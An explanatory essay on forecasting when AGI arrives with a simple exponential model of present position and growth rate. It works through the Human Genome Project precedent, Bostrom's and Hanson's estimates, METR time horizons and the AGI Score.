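# Forecasting when AGI arrives from an uncertain present position and an uncertain growth rate

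## The model and its two unknowns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, whereas narrower systems match them only at particular tasks. Definitions vary, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, or extending a measured trend. The simplest way to extend a trend requires two numbers: how far AI has come and how fast it is advancing.

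The model represents progress in AI as a path from 0, no AI at all, to 1, full AGI. AI today is somewhere in between, at position a, the fraction of the path already covered. The growth rate, r, is the percentage by which that position grows in a year. Because the percentage applies to the current position and not to the whole path, growth of 10% a year moves AI from 10% to 11% in the next year, not to 20%, and each yearly step is larger than the last.

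Each modeller has to say what counts as reaching 1, and the choice can move the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

### From a position to a date

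Suppose that the growth rate stays the same every year (growth that speeds up or slows down needs a different equation). After one year the position is a·(1 + r), after two years a·(1 + r)², and so on. The algebra is easier with the same growth in continuous form, g = ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm. The position after t years is then

a(t) = a · exp(g·t)

AGI arrives at the time T when the position reaches 1, so

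a · exp(g·T) = 1

Dividing both sides by a gives exp(g·T) = 1/a. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives g·T = ln(1/a), and dividing by g leaves

T = ln(1/a) / g

The numerator, ln(1/a), is the log distance, L. It measures how much multiplicative growth remains, and g measures how much of that growth occurs each year.

Take a position of 1% that doubles every year. The log distance is ln 100, or 4.61. Doubling means r = 100%, so g = ln 2, or 0.693. Dividing the first by the second gives 6.6 years. A check by hand agrees: the position runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64% over six years and would stand at 128% after seven, so it crosses 100% in between. (An easy mistake is to put r into the formula in place of g. That gives 4.6 years, which is two years too early.)

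Progress looks slow for most of the 6.6 years. Halfway through, the position is only 10%, and it goes from 50% to 100% in the final year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that exponential growth generally seems slow at first, yet each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth put together. Someone who watched the position go from 1% to 2% in a year, and expected one more percentage point every year, would forecast another 98 years, whereas steady doubling would take 5.6 years.

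Counting in doublings makes the formula easier to read. The number of doublings still to come is ln(1/a) / ln 2, which depends only on the position. The doubling time, the number of years each doubling takes, is ln 2 / g, which depends only on the growth rate. Multiply the two and the arrival time comes back. From 1% there are always 6.6 doublings to go, and the growth rate decides whether they take four years or half a century:

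| Growth per year (r) | Continuous rate (g) | Doubling time | Years from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 48.3 |
| 59% | 0.462 | 18 months | 10.0 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 12 months | 6.6 |
| 228% | 1.188 | 7 months | 3.9 |

The bottom row uses the doubling time that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* fits to a measure of model capabilities. The paper cautions that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. The 18-month row matches a calculation in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020). Kendiukhov used processor speed as a crude stand-in for machine intelligence, put the human brain a hundred times ahead of the best computers, and calculated that computers would reach parity in 9.97 years.

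Kendiukhov also explained how the two inputs differ. Because the position enters through a logarithm, a tenfold error in it shifts the date by a fixed amount, just under five years at that growth rate. Even overestimating AI's present level by a factor of 100,000 would shift the date by less than 25 years. This is a strength of the model, but it depends on fast growth. At 10% a year, a tenfold error shifts the date by 24 years. The position can also be uncertain by far more than a factor of ten. The estimates of the brain's computing power that Kendiukhov cites run from 3×10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, against 10^17 for Summit, a leading supercomputer of the time. Machines had already passed the brain on the lowest estimate, but had 40 years to go on the highest, even at the faster growth rate.

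### The genome precedent

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives an example with almost exactly the numbers of the worked case. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a Fortune profile, reports his account of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. In his account, the project had 15 years to finish. After seven years it had finished 1%, and critics called the goal impossible. But 1% doubled every year for seven years reaches 100%, and the project ended on schedule.

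Kurzweil's 2005 book, quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, uses an earlier starting point, 1990, when biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or more. Going from one ten-thousandth to the whole genome takes 13.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, the project would finish in 2003, the year it actually finished.

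Official counts from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), one of the project's leaders, broadly support this. NHGRI put the completed share of the sequence at about 6% in autumn 1998, and its *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* gave close to 10% a few months later. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the June 2000 draft covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome, and 28% of that draft was in finished form, so about a quarter of the gene-containing part was finished. By April 2003, two and a half years ahead of the deadline, that share had reached 99%. Going from 6% to 99% takes four doublings, which the project made in about four and a half years. The first two took less than two years and the last two nearly three. Kurzweil's starting figure also looks rough, since the completed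 share would have had to grow sixfold in about a year to go from 1% in 1997 to 6% in 1998.

This was an easy case because the endpoint was known and progress could be counted. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*, an independent running tally, measured progress against an estimated total of 3.0 to 3.2 billion letters, and the true figure fell within that range. A stretch of DNA counted as finished when it had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps that the technology of the day could close, so two people with the same data would get nearly the same percentage.

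Even here the endpoint depended on a definition. The project had excluded the most repetitive regions, about 8% of the genome, from its scope. A complete sequence came only in 2022, when the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published *The complete sequence of a human genome*. That sequence had 3.055 billion letters and still lacked a gapless Y chromosome. With a position of 92% and yearly doubling, the formula gives about six weeks for the remaining distance, but it took 19 years. The consortium of 2003 had wound down its industrial-scale effort, and the regions it left needed technology that did not yet exist. The formula cannot represent a final part that is harder than the rest.

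AGI has no agreed total and no agreed unit of progress, though the economist Robin Hanson has tried asking researchers what fraction of the way to human ability their own fields have come. Kurzweil applied the genome story to technology in general and told O'Keefe's 2007 audience that humanity was near its own 1% moment. It is unclear what total he meant. Yearly doubling from 1% in 2007 would have reached 100% by 2014, but Kurzweil's date for computers surpassing human intelligence was 2027. The 1% figure is consistent with that date only if it refers to some other endpoint or if each doubling takes about three years.

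A review of Kurzweil's book makes a different complaint, that he picked technologies that grew exponentially and left out those that did not. Readers of the review suggested examples of the latter, including aircraft speed, where the record for a crewed plane dated from 1976. The genome project shows that a steady percentage growth rate can take a project from a small fraction done to completion, but it gives no reason to think that any other field will sustain such a rate.

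### Bounds in place of single values

No single person invented the two-input form, and forecasters have reached it in different ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) is an early and unusually clear example. Bostrom, a philosopher, asked when the best supercomputers would match the raw processing power of a human brain. The fastest machine of December 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion operations a second. Bostrom had two estimates for the brain: 100 trillion, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina, and 100,000 trillion, from a count of neurons and synapses. The present position was therefore either 1.5% or 0.0015% of the brain's processing power. The growth rate was also uncertain, with computer speed doubling every 12 or every 18 months, depending on which data one trusted.

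Two positions and two growth rates give four dates. Bostrom's were 2004 and 2008 for the smaller brain estimate, and 2015 and 2024 for the larger. Most of these are slightly later than the formula alone gives, which is the start of 2004, the start of 2007, the end of 2013 and the end of 2021. The hardware arrived on time, since Summit had reached even the larger estimate by 2020, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. Bostrom had treated software as a separate problem, and a forecast based on processing power can only predict when hardware will reach a given level.

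*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) handles the same two unknowns differently. It sets present capability at 0, the limit of current research methods at 1, and AGI at 0.5, a placement that does not enter the growth equations. The zero is only a choice of coordinates, and it would not work in the formula above, where a position of zero stays at zero whatever the growth rate. In its baseline case, the paper also chooses the growth rate so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with recent expert opinion. That date is therefore an assumption and not fresh evidence for 2050. Readers of any such model should check whether its date was chosen in the same way.

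Bostrom's method of carrying a low and a high value for each input through the calculation suits AGI well. A modeller who starts with a position of 8% and growth of 40% a year will get an arrival time of 7.5 years, which is more precise than either input justifies. It is more honest to state the lowest and highest values that seem defensible and see which dates follow. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use forecasts to lay out a range of scenarios worth preparing for, rather than build a plan around one date.

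Suppose the present position lies between 1% and 30% of full AGI, and growth lies between 10% and 100% a year. These bounds are invented to show the arithmetic, not fitted to data, so the results are not a forecast. The seven-month doubling time in the table above, for example, implies growth well above 100% a year. The earliest arrival combines the most advanced position with the fastest growth and is ln(1/0.3) / ln 2, or 1.7 years, away. The latest combines the least advanced position with the slowest growth and is ln 100 / ln 1.1, or 48.3 years, away. Every other pair of values within the bounds gives a date between these two.

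Bounds leave open which of those dates is likely. They mark what the modeller is willing to consider and assign no weight to anything inside. It would be a mistake to read the midpoint of 1.7 and 48.3, which is 25 years, as a best guess. A probability distribution is a much stronger statement, because it says how likely each part of the range is. (A 90% interval is different again: it comes from a distribution and leaves a 10% chance that the truth lies outside.)

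The same bounds are compatible with very different distributions. If one modeller treats every percentage point between 1% and 30% as equally likely, the chance that AI's position is below 10% is 31%. Another modeller might reason that nobody knows even the order of magnitude, and treat every doubling within the range as equally likely, so that 1% to 2% gets the same weight as 10% to 20%. The chance is then 68%. The bounds don't determine which modeller is right, so anyone who wants the probability that AGI arrives within ten years has to choose a distribution and defend it.

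## Choosing the scale on which progress is measured

The invented bounds of 1% and 30% are percentages of a quantity not yet specified. Anyone making a real forecast has to specify it, because the same program can be 10% of the way to a goal on one scale and 86% of the way on another.

In chess, a gap of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player has ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a chess program is rated 2,400 and the goal is 2,800. Measured in rating points, the program is 86% of the way there. Measured by its odds against a 2,800-rated opponent, it is 10% of the way, since it wins once for every ten losses and an equal player would win once for every loss. Both scales are legitimate. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with some constants to match an older ranking system.

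If the program gains 50 points a year, it will reach 2,800 in eight years. The same gains multiply its odds by 1.33 each year, and the formula T = L / g again gives eight years. But extending the odds in a straight line gives 36 years, because they rose from 7.5% of the target to 10% last year, and the other 90 percentage points would take 36 years at 2.5 a year. So the date does not depend on the scale, provided that the forecaster assumes the kind of growth that progress follows on that scale. Assuming the wrong kind may explain some of the longest forecasts of human-level AI, which run to centuries.

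### Hanson's survey

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson compared how far AI had come in the previous twenty years with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just returned to a conference in the field. He guessed that, in the areas closest to his own work, researchers had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in those twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration.

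Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to about 15 experts, mostly at conferences and private events. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie gave one of the highest answers, 20% for natural language processing, while Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for human-understandable explanation. Two experts said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had already passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it at the start of the period, because someone defining a field in hindsight could limit it to what had succeeded.

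Hanson turned such an answer into a date by assuming that progress would continue at a constant rate. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 400 years in total, so it has 380 left. A field that covers 10% has 180 left. In his 2012 post, Hanson estimated at least a century and perhaps a great many, and he later gave two to four centuries as the time for half of the subfields to reach human level. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put AI at least a century away. The method also magnifies disagreement. Cardie's answer implies 80 more years, and Husfeldt's implies almost 4,000.

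AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's sample and to its own 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. For each answer in the 2016 survey, the group divided the researcher's years in the field by the fraction of the distance covered, which gives the length of the whole journey. It then subtracted the years already spent and the four years between the survey and 2020. It assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The medians in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* are far apart:

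| Respondents | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in the field | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson had asked only people with twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap between 372 and 36, though the figure of 142 comes from just eight people. AI Impacts offers two possible reasons why veterans' answers imply later dates: most of the progress may have been recent, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

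Exponential growth would produce the first effect by itself. A field at 10% of human level that grows by 10% a year would reach human level in about 24 years. A researcher who extrapolates in a straight line from the past five years would instead expect it to take 119 years. A veteran who does the same from the past twenty would expect 211, because that period includes more of the slow early years. The surveys can't show whether respondents extrapolated this way, but many did report acceleration. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's sample, four of the nine who answered that part (44%) said so.

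The 2016 respondents also gave direct estimates of when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median was 40 years, which again gives 2056. That looks like confirmation, but the survey also asked about the date in other ways and got less consistent answers. (How these experts' estimates have held up since is a matter for the discussion of checking forecasts.)

### The objection from computing power

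The researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman criticized linear extrapolation itself, beginning with an example about money. A sum that grows by 10% a year takes about 241 years to increase ten-billion-fold. It takes 217 years to reach the first tenth of the target and only 24 more to cover the other nine tenths. An investor who reached the first tenth and multiplied the time taken by ten would expect the full increase to take 2,174 years, about nine times the true figure. Tracking the logarithm of the sum avoids this error. On that scale, a tenth of the way is one tenfold increase out of ten, which takes 24 years, so multiplying by ten gives the right answer.

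Xu and Shulman point out that the computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years Hanson asked experts about. A forecast "at current rates of progress" therefore assumes that computing power will keep growing at about that pace. To project growth over the full 372 years, they used more cautious long-run trends and ignored the recent surge in AI spending. If world output grew 3.5% a year, the money available for the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 10^5. If the price of computation fell tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar would buy 10^48 times as much. The largest training run could then use about 10^53 times as much computation.

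GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so this multiple implies that the largest training run of 2392 would use around 10^76. Xu and Shulman reckoned that this is far more than all the computation in the evolution of animal and human intelligence, and more than conventional computers could do with all the solar energy that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution did produce human intelligence, so they found it absurd that AI researchers would need so much more. They concluded that the straight line must be wrong and that the progress experts perceive would speed up as computing power grew, with much of it coming in the last few multiplications.

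Chimpanzees support that last point. Their brains are within a factor of ten of human brains in size, and they appeared more than 99% of the way through evolution's timespan. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level. Someone who measured evolution by its visible results would have seen very little progress until near the end.

One reply is that computing power may not be the bottleneck. If researchers would not know how to build AGI even with unlimited computers, then the 10^53 figure means only that computers will be plentiful while everyone waits for ideas, and ideas might accumulate at a constant rate. Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has suggested that better hardware drives progress in algorithms by making more ideas practical to try. Others can, but they have to believe that a vast increase in the ability to run experiments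 would barely speed up the search for ideas.

The objection also does less to identify the right date than to rule out a wrong one. If progress comes from multiplying inputs, it slows when the multiplying slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of this kind with OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power. In that illustration, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 rather than 2029. A forecaster who replaces the straight line with steady exponential growth is assuming that the inputs will keep multiplying at a steady rate.

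### One answer read both ways

If a respondent says that a field covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years, linear extrapolation gives 380 more years. Exponential extrapolation also requires knowing where the field stood at the beginning of those 20 years, which Hanson did not ask.

Suppose it stood at 1% of human level. The distance still to cover was then 99 percentage points, and 5% of that is 4.95, so the field is now at 5.95%. It has grown by a factor of 5.95 in 20 years, which makes g = ln 5.95 / 20, or 0.089. The log distance that remains is ln(1/0.0595), or 2.82. Dividing gives about 32 years. Other starting positions give other dates:

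| Position 20 years ago | Position now | Growth per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 21.7% | 15 |
| 1% | 5.95% | 9.3% | 32 |
| 4% | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62 |
| 20% | 24% | 0.9% | 157 |

A lower starting position gives an earlier arrival because the survey answer fixes the gain at about five percentage points. That gain is a fifty-fold increase if the field started at 0.1%, but an increase of only a fifth if it started at 20%. The whole range from 15 to 157 years comes from one answer by one expert, who never gave a starting position.

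Moving the start even closer to zero makes the date earlier. From 0.01%, the time left is under ten years, and it shrinks towards zero as the start does. At exactly zero the calculation fails, because growth by any percentage leaves zero at zero and ln(1/a) becomes infinite. A straight line can start at zero because it adds the same amount each year. The model can therefore use "no AI at all" as the bottom of its scale, but the modeller has to start the path at a later date, when the position was already above zero.

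The scale also needs a real zero, because the position a and the growth rate are both ratios. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a critique of AI measures, illustrates this with temperature. The step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero.

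Many AI measures, like the Celsius scale, have an arbitrary zero. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into a single index of capability. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index was new and now scores 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. On the original scale, Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, which looks like 22% annual growth when measured against 2.7. If Epoch AI had set the zero ten units lower, the same progress would look like growth of under 5%. Such an index can therefore support a straight-line forecast, but not a percentage growth rate.

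### Four candidate scales

A scale suits the simple form of the model if growth on it is roughly exponential, it has an endpoint that a sceptic could accept as full AGI, and the modeller can read today's position off it. No scale in common use meets all three conditions.

| Scale | Roughly exponential growth? | Defensible endpoint? | Present position readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | No, it cannot pass 100% | Full marks on that test only | Yes |
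| Time horizon | Yes, so far | Disputed, from one month to infinity | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| Effective compute | Yes | Nobody knows the amount needed | Often undisclosed |
| Share of tasks automated | Only early on | Close to 100% of a named set of tasks | Rough guesses |

**Test scores** are the easiest to read. The AGI Score, for instance, grades AI systems from 0% to 100% across a range of mental abilities. But the two ends of a test's scale do not mark the points the model needs, because a system can score zero on a hard exam and still have some ability, or get full marks without having mastered the subject. The spacing between scores also depends on the tasks the designer chose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that a ten-point gain early on may reflect very different real progress from a ten-point gain later, since the designer may have packed the test with tasks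 of similar difficulty.

Test makers also replace tests that have become too easy, and joining the old series of scores to the new one requires another choice of scale. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted the scores to log-odds, a change in score on the old test matched a change of almost the same size on the new one (a slope of 0.98). The slope was 1.31 with raw percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. Six systems are too few to settle which conversion is best.

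**Time horizon** fits the model's growth assumption much better. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR's test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for systems released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The scale also has a natural zero, since no task can take negative time.

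The chess problem applies here too, however. Lewis found that the raw share of METR's tasks that models solve rises in roughly straight lines, and that each gain of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. The same results can therefore be described as steady gains on the test or as exponential gains in time horizon. Lewis also doubts that the horizon measures capability itself. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every additional minute represented the same amount of capability, that single update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

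This is a good reason not to describe Opus 4.6 as more than twice as capable. It matters less for forecasting a date, which needs only a regular trend and an endpoint that coincides with AGI. The greater risk to such a forecast is that the trend may not stay regular. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding suggests that the next tenfold increase may be harder or easier than the last.

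The position and the number of doublings left depend on where the scale ends. METR has used a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. With that as the endpoint, METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 is a position of 2.9%, with 5.1 doublings to go. If the endpoint is a working year of 2,000 hours, the position falls to 0.24% and the doublings rise to 8.7. The choice of endpoint has a limited effect on the forecast date, as do errors in the position. At one doubling every seven months, making the endpoint ten times longer adds just under two years.

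There is a good argument that AGI would have no limit on the length of tasks it could do, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the limits of its method. If so, any finite horizon is 0% of the way there, and steady exponential growth never reaches AGI. Forecasters who accept the argument have to assume that growth speeds up, and they have little data on how sharply. In the AI Futures model, that assumption alone can move the forecast for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Even an infinite horizon might fall short of AGI. Ord points out that a system with one would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's collection but could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

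Measuring the present position has become harder as AI has improved. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or from 1.1% to 12% of a one-month endpoint. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that the published series ended that month with Claude Mythos. The measurement also depends on the kind of work and on how much the tester spends. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that longer tasks need more tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, so a tester who caps the number of tokens can understate how long a task the model could manage.

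**Effective compute** follows most directly from Xu and Shulman's argument, because it counts the inputs that drive progress. Developers increase both the computation they use and the efficiency of their algorithms by multiples, so effective compute naturally grows exponentially. Its weakness is the endpoint, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, and no amount may be enough. Ord argues that present designs with unlimited compute could still fail at work whose quality no simple procedure can check, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

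Data on the present position are also incomplete. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 whose developers keep the weights private, including every such system released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which leaves little data for converting one scale into the other.

**The share of tasks automated** comes closest to what most people mean by AGI, at least if the tasks cover the whole economy. But it can't keep growing exponentially, since a share of 60% cannot double. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore uses an S-shaped curve, in which the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and ever more slowly near 100%. Because the curve never reaches 100%, the model uses 99% as its endpoint. Its estimate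 for January 2026, between 25% and 50%, was an educated guess. It could not be calculated from an AI's time horizon, because doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation; the failures that remain may take more human work to fix.

On METR's curve, the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) grow exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. Moving from a 50% share to 99% raises the odds from 1:1 to 99:1, which takes 6.6 doublings, even though the share itself less than doubles. Starting from 25% takes 8.2. By coincidence, going from 1% to 100% on an ordinary exponential path also takes 6.6 doublings, so a modeller who puts AI at 50% on one scale and another who puts it at 1% on a different scale may have the same number of doublings left.

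METR's model uses two scales. It measures growth in effective compute and sets the endpoint as a share of research tasks automated, which people can picture. This combination is sensible, but the modeller then has to know how much automation a given increase in compute produces. METR's guesses imply that going from 50% to 73% of tasks could take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% could take from a thousand to more than a hundred million times as much.

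## Setting bounds on the present position

After choosing a scale, a modeller has to estimate where AI now stands on it. This requires defining full AGI, looking for evidence that AI has come at least a certain distance (the floor) and no further than another (the ceiling), and deciding how likely each position in between is.

The endpoint has to be set before AI is measured against it, because someone who has already seen the results can choose an endpoint that suits them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues for fixing the list of required abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop an awkward ability without openly revising the definition. The level required matters as much as the list. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide human thinking into ten faculties and compare AI with a representative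 sample of adults who finished secondary school. Beating the median adult on all ten faculties would be a reasonable endpoint, and so would reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, but a system that had reached the first could still be far from the second.

A forecaster who predicts "AGI" without specifying a level could be describing something that already exists. Google DeepMind's earlier scale, Levels of AGI, has several grades, and Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that its creators put current systems at "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

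Work that AI has already done is evidence for a lower bound on its present position. Tasks that full AGI must be able to do, but that current AI can't, are evidence for an upper bound. Both kinds of evidence are easier to find when someone has graded AI one ability at a time.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI Score covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and 100% is full AGI. The definition describes tasks and gives examples, so anyone can grade a system, but two graders may disagree.

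| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

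Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film a user showed the system last weekend. Both models score zero because their developers froze them after training, so they could not learn from use.

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two totals in August 2026. The 57% is therefore the score of the best model they had graded by late 2025, and newer systems would probably score higher.

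Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, has also tried to judge how hard the other 43 points will be to gain. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) asked whether each gap needed ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a rethinking of the whole field. They put most of the gaps in the first group. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. They expected memory storage to need a breakthrough and called it the most uncertain gap. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added in a note on the article that newer models had made him more confident in those figures. But a system could score 95% with only half marks for memory, so that score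 is a looser endpoint than it sounds.

### Making weak abilities count for more

The AGI Score is an ordinary average, so a gain in mathematics can make up for having no memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a system that completely lacks an essential ability isn't general, however well it does elsewhere. He proposes a stricter way to combine the same ten grades.

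The method uses a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the grades, each as a percentage of full marks, then

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten grades' product. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the grades' reciprocals. A system with two abilities, at 90% and 10%, has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%. A system at 50% on both would get 50% under all three.

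Fourati does not pick one value of p. The coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values from −1 to 1:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24% |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, one point above the published total. The last column is the sum of the three middle values and half of each end value, divided by four. For GPT-5 that is (16 + 50 + 29) / 4, or 23.75.

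The stricter measure, the coherence score, cuts GPT-5's position by more than half. At an assumed 50% growth a year, a position of 58% is 1.3 years from 100%, and a position of 24% is 3.5 years away. The actual difference in a forecast is smaller, because the coherence score also shows faster growth. GPT-5's ordinary average is about twice GPT-4's, but its coherence score is more than three times as high. On a log scale, the growth still needed after GPT-5 was about 0.7 times the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by the ordinary average, and about 1.2 times by the coherence score. A modeller who takes the position from one measure and the growth rate from the other will get a date that neither measure supports.

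The geometric mean of any set that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's score of 16 at p = 0 depends entirely on that choice. If a grader gave GPT-5 1% for memory rather than 0%, the ordinary average would rise by only a tenth of a point, but the coherence score would rise from 24% to about 36%. The difference between no memory and almost none is hard to measure and should not move a forecast that much.

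Fourati also argues that the coherence score is realistic because it is close to models' results on difficult tests. GPT-5's 24% was near the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% was near its 6% on a hard reasoning exam. But by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Fourati calculates that a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory gets a coherence score of 38%. Unless GPT-5.5 had acquired long-term memory, its coherence score was far below its ARC-AGI-2 score, and the earlier match was a coincidence.

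The coherence score is better used as a second way to summarise the same grades. A modeller who has only the ordinary average might place GPT-5 between 50% and 65%. The coherence score is stricter, and it shows that a lower bound of 50% is too high for anyone who thinks weak abilities hold back strong ones.

### Whether one number can describe uneven progress

A more basic objection is that no single position can describe a system that is superhuman at some things and incapable of others. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that an AI that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would be severely limited by a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten grades with the total. Burnell and colleagues go further and propose a profile with no overall score. They expect a significant weakness in any one faculty to leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks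 that most people can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that nine abilities stand at 60% and the tenth at 1%, and that each grows by 50% a year until it reaches 100%. The average position is 54%, and the formula gives 1.5 years. The nine strong abilities reach 100% in 1.3 years, but the weak one takes 11.4. If AGI requires all ten, the forecast based on the average is about ten years too early.

The model doesn't need an average, because AGI arrives when the last required ability does. The modeller can instead estimate the position and growth rate of whichever ability will take longest, and the position is still a single number. In the example, the right position was 1%. The objection is therefore a strong one against averaging but a much weaker one against the model.

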